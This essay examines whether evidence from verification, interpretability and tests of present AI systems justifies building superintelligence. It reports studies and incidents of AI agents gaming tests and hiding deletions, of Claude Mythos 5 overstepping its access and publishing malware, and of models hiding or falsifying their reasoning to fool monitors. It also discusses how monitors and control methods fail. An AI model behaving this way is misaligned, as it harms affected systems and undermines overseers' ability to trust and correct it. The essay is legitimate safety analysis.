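Carlsmith's main worry about long pauses is that governments can watch large data centres but can't easily watch research on algorithms. One estimate is that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, but automated research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could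 hold back dangerous development for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades. That limit matters less if the early years of a pause are also the most productive.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but doesn't want the AI industry to regulate itself. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as employees. He cites banks, some of which have supervisors working alongside their staff, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires them. Karpf argues that evaluators invited by Anthropic would either need salaries like those of its engineers, paid by people invested in the company, or would soon be applying for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

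Karpf is a little unfair to Amodei, because Amodei calls on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies. But until governments do so, Karpf's objection holds. It is most serious at the end of a slowdown, when a company that has waited for months and wants to resume would be hosting the people who decide whether it can.

### When nobody says how the slowdown ends

A stop to development with no condition for resuming makes evidence about control irrelevant. Regulators would have to treat a developer who had solved the control problem the same as one who had done nothing, so developers would have less reason to pay for safety research. Carlsmith expects such proposals to win less support, and thinks a plan for restraint should include "green-lighting", a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough.

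Continuing the stop could also become more dangerous than building superintelligence. At Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year, thirty years without superintelligence would carry about a 3% chance of some other existential catastrophe. If developers had meanwhile reduced the risk from superintelligence to 1%, and launching it would remove the other dangers, continuing to wait would be a mistake. And if Carlsmith is right about algorithms, the stop would eventually end when somebody evaded it, and that person is unlikely to be the most careful developer.

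Conditions that nobody can meet have nearly the same effect. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would demand a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus, or who would keep waiting at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling. The October 2025 Statement could impose such a condition if people read "broad" as "nearly unanimous". Carlsmith instead favours continuing restraint at every level of capability, with standards that developers can realistically meet before each new stage. Regulators could change the standards if, for example, unapproved projects were catching up.

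There are good reasons to leave the condition for resuming development open at first. Nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough, and companies can train their models to pass a test that regulators announce too early. Approval is also difficult between rival countries, because an inspector checking whether an American system is safe may need to see how it works, and the American government will worry that the details will reach China. Carlsmith accepts that a simple stop could still be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough. Governments that impose one could at least say who will decide whether to resume, what those people will measure, and when they must report.

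## Whether proof on narrow components extends to a whole system

If a slowdown is to end when there is enough evidence that AI can be controlled, someone must judge that evidence, and most of it concerns one component at a time. Researchers prove that a program can't crash, work out what one part of a neural network does, or test a single agent and find that it follows the rules. Each result shows that a component has a certain property under certain conditions. But components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as some drugs are. To conclude that the whole system is safe, someone must also show that those conditions hold in real use, that the properties together rule out the harm in question, and that the components don't affect one another in ways nobody tested.

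Proving that one component is safe may reduce the total risk by less than that component's share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe: 5 points through a bug in the software that confines it, 5 by persuading its handlers to release it, and 10 through access that people have deliberately given it. A perfect proof that the software has no such bug would lower the total to 15% only if the other risks stayed the same. But a system that looks for a bug and finds none may turn to persuasion instead, in which case the proof removes fewer than 5 points, and perhaps hardly any.

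### A machine-checked proof about software

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has some property. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input that its statement describes. These proofs are long and tedious, so people rely on a small program called the kernel to check each step.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as a defence against AI that can now easily find and exploit bugs. The project started with *fuzz tests*, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these tests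 that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The work took a few weeks.

This is a strong result, because no amount of testing could have covered every input, but it holds only under narrow conditions. The proofs cover single-threaded programs, compiled for RISC-V chips, running on a mathematical model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Most servers use other chips, and compiling a library for one of those produces a different program, which the proof doesn't cover. Claude also patched some bugs along the way, so some of the guarantees only help people who install the patched version.

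More importantly, a library can be dangerous without crashing. For example, a password checker that accepted every password could still satisfy a no-crash proof. For a system built on these libraries to be safe, they must also compute the right answers, the real machine must match the model, and the rest of the software must be sound. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about verification but gets little confidence from hearing that a system has been "formally verified", because people use the term to mean so many different things.

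*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proves properties closer to what users care about. It verifies the machine code of the library that encrypts messages for the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs establish authentication and forward secrecy, among other properties. (Forward secrecy means that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.) AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which were checked with Lean, a proof-checking system. People therefore have to trust only about 26,000 lines (0.4% of the total), which state the properties and describe how the chip behaves. A mistake in those lines could make the rest of the proof irrelevant. The proofs also don't rule out a thief reading the messages on an unlocked phone.

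The most direct use of such proofs for superintelligence is containment. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. According to the agenda, verification would eliminate entire classes of vulnerability and protect many components, but it would not remove all risk. Such proofs strengthen the case for studying a dangerous model more than the case for launching it, because a launched system could do harm through the permissions people give it, without exploiting a bug.

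### Provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to use proof for far more than securing software libraries. In *Provably safe systems*, they call it the only path that guarantees controlled AGI. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false or do something provably impossible. People can also check a proof with little computation, even if they distrust the AI that wrote it. They therefore propose chips that run only programs with a proof of safety, and similar rules for DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories. A terrorist group that wanted AI's help to make and release a virus would then fail at every stage.

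Producing a program of this kind takes four steps: discovering a suitable algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing it, and proving that it meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping them. In 2023 they thought the hard steps were writing the program and proving it correct.

AI has since made both much easier, which answers the old complaint that verification is too expensive. Kleppmann (2025) foresaw this in *Prediction* and pointed out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model can try again. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a specialist working alone with consumer AI subscriptions reports verifying every layer of a system, from the application down to the chip design, in five weeks. The specialist doesn't claim that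 others could do the same, but almost no one could have done it a few years ago.

Making proofs easier to produce does not make it easier to specify what should be proved. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe that the bottleneck has moved to specifying properties, modelling the system and choosing assumptions. They were writing for a company that sells verification and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but other evidence supports it. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files for OpenAI's mathematics papers (13%) did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. No checker can catch this error, because a proof of the wrong theorem is still a valid proof. Rules in ordinary language are harder to formalize than mathematical statements, which are about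 as precise as statements get. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of such rules into formal ones are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning.

Cryptographers can define a secret message fairly precisely, but nobody has an equally precise definition of "do no harm". For example, a medical system that prescribed chemotherapy would sometimes break the rule "take no action that causes a death", while one that let every patient die untreated might not. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct is complex, and suggest starting with easier problems like computer security.

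Proving that a system does no harm would also require a model of everything its actions affect. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a proof could start from, and nobody could measure the world precisely enough to apply such rules. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* thinks some proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't know what much of human RNA does. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who adds that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. That seems a smaller problem than the gaps in biology, because engineers routinely rely on present physics, though a superintelligence would be unusually good at finding the exceptions.

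Defenders of provable safety have a good partial answer, which is to prove something simple and overcautious. A DNA synthesiser could reject every sequence that isn't on an approved list, and an engineer could verify that it does so without needing any theory of biology. Proof will probably help most with simple rules like this. But the synthesiser would be less useful, and somebody would still have to decide what goes on the list.

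### An explanation of one part of a neural network

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to verify language models directly, because the models' inner workings are too messy. They hope researchers can instead discover the algorithm a network has learned, rewrite it as an ordinary program, and verify that. This depends on *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

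The talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers, and an automated method examined the network and wrote a Python program that implements what it had learned. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers the network never saw in training. This proof applies to the program and doesn't show that the network does the same thing on every input. That limitation doesn't matter if developers discard the network and run the program, as Tegmark and Omohundro would like, but it matters a great deal if they keep using the network because no one can extract a program that does everything it does.

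Explanations of larger models often concern a single signal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines why AI agents cheat on programming tasks after seeing another agent cheat successfully. One possible reason is that they treat the success as permission. Vaid tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a *probe*, a simple detector that reads the activity in one layer of a network. The probe's scale ran from 0, for a model working alone, to 1, for a model with explicit permission to cheat. The model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without the "accepted" label.

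This is fairly good evidence that that layer represents something like permission. It is weaker evidence that the label makes a difference, because the confidence intervals overlap (0.36 to 0.61 with the label and 0.22 to 0.47 without it). The probe also can't show that the signal causes the cheating, or that larger models work the same way.

A safeguard would need to meet a much higher standard. If developers want to rely on a probe that detects deception, they have to know that the model can't deceive anyone without triggering it. Even a complete explanation of one part of the network doesn't establish this, because another part might perform the same function. Explaining 95% of what a model does isn't enough either, because a rare and dangerous behaviour could lie entirely in the other 5%. Partial explanations are therefore much more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out.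 One well-confirmed sign of deception is a good reason to cancel a launch, but finding none in the parts that researchers understand is only a weak reason to go ahead.

### An agent that behaves well alone

A safety test of an agent measures behaviour directly, so it avoids some of these difficulties. But people now run many agents in teams, where each agent is also a component.

In Vaid's main experiments, agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, which was labeled "accepted" if it had passed. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared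 with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A developer who had tested these agents only one at a time could have truthfully reported that 93% followed the rules.

Some of the cheating had nothing to do with teammates. Agents in teams were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty file and no such sentence. So even the reassuring result for single agents depended on leaving this ordinary sentence out of their instructions.

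Catching the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. The reviewer would probably have rejected most of the new cheats too, so little bad code might have got through. But a developer would have been wrong to count the reviewer and the agents' honesty as two independent safeguards.

Warnings worked better, provided they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. When the file didn't label the cheat as accepted, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent and to 2 with two warnings. Once the file showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Reversing an acceptance later also helped, but 68% of agents in that experiment still cheated, down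 from 96%.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model on one kind of task, usually with a planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This shows that cheating doesn't always spread, although Vaid notes that other researchers found the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

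Teams of Claude agents can fail in a different way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14.

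Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about 5 for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent does, or even from how the same team behaves on another task.

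Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams kept to their own modules, so each could do its assigned job properly while nobody took responsibility for the whole program. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they account much less clearly for the gap on the news task.

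Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but left one model 8 points short on the news task. The target was only to match a single agent, so the remedy can't make up for an agent that was already unsafe.

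A single agent can also take steps that are each safe but together lead to an unsafe outcome. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe outcome. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight, which is allowed, before a safety filter blocks the replacement booking.

Both studies of agent groups found useful remedies through fairly simple experiments, which is a reason to allow time for more such experiments before launching a system that depends on large teams of agents.

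### Reading a claim about a component

A *safety case* is an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists what makes a formal proof good evidence in one, including whether the verified model corresponds to the real system and whether readers can trace the assumptions. Much the same questions apply to explanations and agent tests:

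1. What exactly did the researchers show, and under what conditions? "No crash on inputs under 64 MB" is a much smaller claim than "secure".
2. Who decided that this was the right property, and how did they check? A valid proof can be about the wrong thing.
3. Do the conditions match real use, down to the chip, the wording of the instructions and the other agents present?
4. What did the researchers leave unexplained, unverified or untested, and could something dangerous be in it?
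5. Has anyone tested the assembled system? Chip designers prove small parts of a chip correct and still run random tests on the larger design.
6. If the component worked perfectly, what would be the easiest remaining way for the system to cause a catastrophe? The remaining risk depends mostly on the answer to this, however good the proof is.

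## Whether success on present AI systems extends to superintelligence

Even if a complete AI system behaves exactly as intended in tests, a developer who treats that result as a reason to build superintelligence sooner has to infer that a method that works on today's models will also work on much stronger ones.

Engineers routinely infer that a method that works on present systems will work on later ones, and they are often right. The inference is less secure for superintelligence because so much would change. A superintelligence would be more capable, but it might also have options that present models lack, such as taking over the world, and people might be unable to check its work. A method could work despite the greater capability and still fail because of either of the other changes.

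### The first test that nobody can repeat

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the periods before and after it becomes able to kill everyone and to stop people from changing its goals. They argue that once AI is able to do these things, it must never try. Developers can test their methods for ensuring this only in the first period, but if the methods fail in the second, nobody will be left to correct them.

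Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing present AI systems to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the real job. Researchers could try to simulate a chance for an AI to seize power. But to know that the AI thinks the same way in the simulation as it would with a real chance, they would need a theory of how it thinks, and nobody would have tested that theory on an AI that had a real chance. The AI's mind might also change a great deal on the way to superintelligence, especially if it designs its own successors.

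This is a good argument that the last step requires an extrapolation, but it doesn't establish that the extrapolation will probably fail. In an online debate about the book, one commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. It works there because nothing inside it depends on the continent. Whether a control method extends to superintelligence similarly depends on what makes it work. If a model behaves well only because it can't get away with misbehaving, the method will fail once the model can, but the method might survive if training has really removed the wish to misbehave.

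In *Giving AIs Safe Motivations* (2025), Carlsmith sets out what developers would have to do to cross this gap. He calls an input *safe* if the AI has no real chance of going rogue successfully, and *dangerous* if it has one. Developers would need to:

1. get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and judge accurately whether it does;
2. make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour on those inputs;
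3. study how its behaviour generalises among safe inputs until they can justifiably expect it to carry over to dangerous ones;
4. give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Most reports of success on present models concern only the first of these tasks. If the AI is faking, developers learn almost nothing from more good behaviour on safe inputs. If it isn't faking, the third task looks more like ordinary science. Researchers can train a model in one kind of situation, predict what it will do in a very different kind, and check. They can repeat this many times before they have to rely on it, which makes Carlsmith's picture more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares's. However, they can practise only in situations where failure is survivable.

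### Whether failures would come early

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak (2025), a computer scientist who works on alignment, rejects the division into before and after. He expects AI to keep improving continuously, as it has so far, with different skills passing the human level at different times. People would then have many chances to get things right. A failure in one generation might leak private data, and one in a later generation might do more serious damage, long before any failure could kill everyone. Researchers could see which methods keep working as models grow, and people would have better AI to help with defence and research.

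Barak also finds it hard to believe that an AI could hide its intentions perfectly for several generations, since it would have to deceive successfully every time while still making mistakes at everything else. He doubts that a method could work one day and fail completely after sixteen more hours of training. He argues that if no result from present systems could change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, their view is closed to evidence.

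Yudkowsky replied in the comments that moving gradually doesn't remove the gap between conditions where people can learn from a failure and conditions where the failure kills them, so a method still has to generalise from the first to the second. That seems right, but it leaves open how far the method has to generalise. Barak frames the problem as learning from the first *n* generations how to handle the next one, which is a much smaller step than going from today's chatbots to superintelligence.

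The step could still be large if progress is fast. Bensinger and colleagues point out that within about a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. Commenting on Barak's post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a more difficult possibility, that AI systems above some capability level X can reliably hide their bad intentions but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study bad intentions only in models below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y. The models they catch may also be a poor guide, because those are the ones that hide their intentions badly. Barak agreed that this would be hard to study, but thought current models could still teach researchers something useful, perhaps that the problem is getting worse.

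Barak doesn't think present methods will scale. He thinks that if people fail, they will fail repeatedly and with increasing harm before an extinction, though he accepts that they might explain away these warnings. This supports continuing to develop AI only at a pace that lets people act on what they learn.

### Controlling only the systems that come first

Some researchers hope to avoid most of the extrapolation from present systems to superintelligence. They would control only the first AI systems able to speed up research enormously, which might be about as capable as people, and use those systems to work out how to align superintelligence. The methods used to control the first systems would then never have to work on a superintelligence.

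*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that control research addresses a small share of the risk. The research it discusses is mostly containment, meant to prevent early systems from deliberately scheming against their developers. Wentworth expects the lethal danger to come from a later superintelligence whose developers wrongly believe they have aligned it, rather than from those early systems.

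This could happen without the early AI sabotaging anything. It might produce "slop", meaning research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Developers could easily accept it, since they can't try out an alignment method on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The AI might also come up with clever arguments for whatever ideas the alignment team already liked. An accurate test showing that the AI wasn't scheming wouldn't correct either mistake.

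Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully. If that chance is 10%, and the superintelligence that follows has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through both stages is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Perfect control of the early systems raises it only to 10%. If the later risk is 20% instead, perfect early control raises the chance from 72% to 80%. So if controlling early systems does not lower the later risk, people who are already fairly optimistic about superintelligence have the most reason to value it.

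Supporters hope that controlling early AI systems would lower the later risk by making those systems' research trustworthy. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that Wentworth had described the limitations reasonably, but Shlegeris still saw no reason to give control work less than about 20% of safety research. He thinks preventing early AI from escaping or sabotaging research is robustly useful. He counts getting good research out of a scheming AI as part of the same problem, and expects the techniques to help somewhat with "moderately superintelligent" models too. Eight months later, Wentworth observed that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement, over how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but that neither had really argued it.

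Wentworth is more persuasive on whether the methods would extend to superintelligence. He says researchers in the field commonly describe their work as focused on AI near the human level and don't expect their methods to work far beyond it. He gives the example of a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, which is manageable while the reasoning is fairly short. But a much stronger system might produce so much reasoning that it resembled the proceedings of a whole society. Nobody could read it all, and reading parts of it might not help, just as a charity's internal discussions about poverty may reveal little about its effect on poverty.

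Under this plan, good control of early systems is a reason to build those systems, perhaps soon. It becomes a reason to build superintelligence only after the early systems have produced alignment research that people have been able to check.

### What the undecidability proof rules out

A more radical doubt is that nobody could contain a superintelligence even in principle, so no success on present systems could ever be enough. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, offer a mathematical proof. It relies on the *halting problem*: Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof goes like this:

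1. Suppose there were a program, Harm, that could always tell whether running a program R on an input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever stops, goes on to do something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops on input I.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since this would work for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

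The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The theorem therefore rules out only a strategy that is both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive. It doesn't rule out one that blocks everything it can't prove harmless, though such a strategy will also block many harmless things.

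A developer also does not need a procedure that works for every possible program. Undecidability means that no single method settles all cases, but people can still settle particular ones. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the "busy beaver" problem, which asks, roughly, how much a very simple program of a given size can write before it stops. The problem is undecidable in general, and in 2016 no one had settled about 40 programs of one small size. In 2024 an online collaboration settled that size completely, with a machine-checked proof. In the same way, a developer might prove that one carefully designed system is safe in some respect.

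Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricted designs won't help, because a superintelligence able to deal with epidemics or poverty must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. This is a serious objection to trying to prove everything about such a system, but a weaker one to restricting what the system can do, since a general-purpose program can run inside a device with very limited outputs.

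The theorem also applies to anything that can run arbitrary programs, including a phone, regardless of how intelligent it is. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones safely without a formal guarantee. They doubt that superintelligence would allow the same "practical safety", but accept that computability theory can't settle the question. Since the theorem applies equally to today's models and to superintelligence, it gives no reason to think that a method will stop working somewhere between them.

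### Weak supervisors and strong students

If developers train a superintelligence, people will have to supervise a system more capable than they are. Nobody can test that kind of supervision yet, so Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a smaller version in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a weak model in place of the people and a strong model in place of the superintelligence.

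They trained a small model on the correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

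For example, if the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and has a ceiling of 90%, the strong model has recovered half the gap. A strong model that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Burns and colleagues found that strong models usually did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. With a technique that encouraged the strong model to keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the weak labels, a GPT-4-class model with a GPT-2-class supervisor recovered nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, models trained without this technique recovered only about 10%, and never more than about 20%.

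The most relevant results here are those on chess puzzles, where stronger students recovered a smaller share of the gap with a given supervisor, although they recovered a larger share on language tasks. Anyone who had tested only the language tasks would have wrongly expected the method to improve with scale on chess too.

Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways in which their experiment may have been too easy. The strong model's training data included people doing similar tasks, but a superintelligence may have abilities that no person has demonstrated. A superintelligence might also find it easy to imitate human mistakes because it will have read so much human writing, whereas the strong models had no such practice at imitating a small model. The strong models were also not trying to deceive anyone, so the experiment does not test whether good behaviour generalises when a model is working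 against its supervisor.

In later work on the adversarial case, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play games in which one tries to oversee or catch the other. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points stronger on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a gap at which the weaker chess player would expect to score about one point in eleven games. The estimate was about 52% for debate but only about 10% for spotting a hidden flaw in code, so a developer who had tested oversight only in debates would have been much too optimistic about overseeing code. Success also became less likely as the systems got stronger.

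In 2026 Anthropic set Claude agents to work on weak-to-strong generalisation. On small models, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it found no significant improvement. This first attempt may have been a poor one, but the impressive result still didn't carry over to a larger model, even though that model was nowhere near superintelligence.

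### The incidents of 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. In each case the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the model to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that real systems installed.

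Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish the task, and that its reasoning was biased, interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the setting was real, but these made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

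Anthropic's audits before release had not found misalignment this severe. None of its tests had paired a task that had no legitimate solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. So a good test result failed to carry over to a new situation even though the model hadn't become more capable. This is a reason to doubt that similar results would carry over to a superintelligence, which would meet many situations that nobody had thought to test.

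The incidents partly support Barak. Failures appeared early and were survivable, and Anthropic learned from them. It has added tests for these behaviours and found that biased reasoning has generally become less common in its newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means for the real world.

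The history of the investigation is less encouraging. Early warnings help only if people notice them and interpret them correctly, and Anthropic took months to do both, although it had every reason to look carefully. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A later search of about 481 million found nothing else as serious. When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in July, it regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It now says that it relied too much on what the models said they believed.

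Containment results were also mixed. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch these behaviours, but one kind of after-the-fact monitor would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's own account of its situation. A more capable model would presumably give more convincing accounts.

None of these incidents tests the gap that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. The separate British evaluation described in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* suggests that we can't assume agents will act openly. Still, people have mostly observed careless behaviour in plain view so far, which doesn't show how a model would behave if it tried to hide its actions and was good at it.

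### Falling rates of cheating

Other evidence suggests that some kinds of control are improving quickly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

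OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. At least in these scenarios, a highly capable agent can do its work almost without cheating, which counts against the idea that more capable models must cheat more. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute similarly concluded from its own tests that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability".

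Developers can choose how to train their models, which is encouraging, but a low cheating rate may not last if they train the next model differently. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other, and Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 18.6% for Hydrogen and 8.0% for Neon. Because rates can differ that much within one company's model family, a few scores are a poor basis for predicting how superintelligence would behave.

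The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a common inference. An August 2026 study by Anthropic provides some evidence for it, finding that models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways (described in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Reducing cheating is therefore probably worthwhile for reasons beyond the cheating itself. But it doesn't follow that a model which doesn't cheat on small tasks is safe when much more is at stake, because a model with bad intentions and good judgement would have no reason to risk exposure over a small task.

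Showing that failures are rare also takes a very large number of tests. If a model completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure, evaluators can be about 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below 0.1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, all resembling the situation in which a failure would matter. Asking the model about its behavior isn't a reliable alternative. The UK AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

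### Models that the public cannot test

Gray Swan ranks released models, but the companies' strongest models are unreleased. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some are difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers reportedly see the most advanced models hiding their reasoning, or writing misleading reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

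If this is accurate, it is the most direct evidence so far that control gets harder as capability increases. But the sources are anonymous, and the article gives no failure rates and doesn't describe the tests. "Impossible to control" could describe a model that defeats every safeguard or one that fails a strict standard once in a thousand runs. Some of the sources think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow for more security.

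The article and the low cheating rates could easily both be accurate. Companies hold back models that behave badly until they behave better, so public scores are skewed towards good behaviour. Cheating could fall with every new release while the newest internal models became steadily harder to control. Anyone using public scores to argue for a faster pace should therefore ask for the same scores on unreleased models, measured when the company first began using them internally.

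### Evidence that would justify more confidence

Good results on present models are fairly weak evidence that a control method will work on superintelligence, partly because developers keep adjusting a method until it succeeds. The evidence would be more convincing if developers could predict where the method will stop working.

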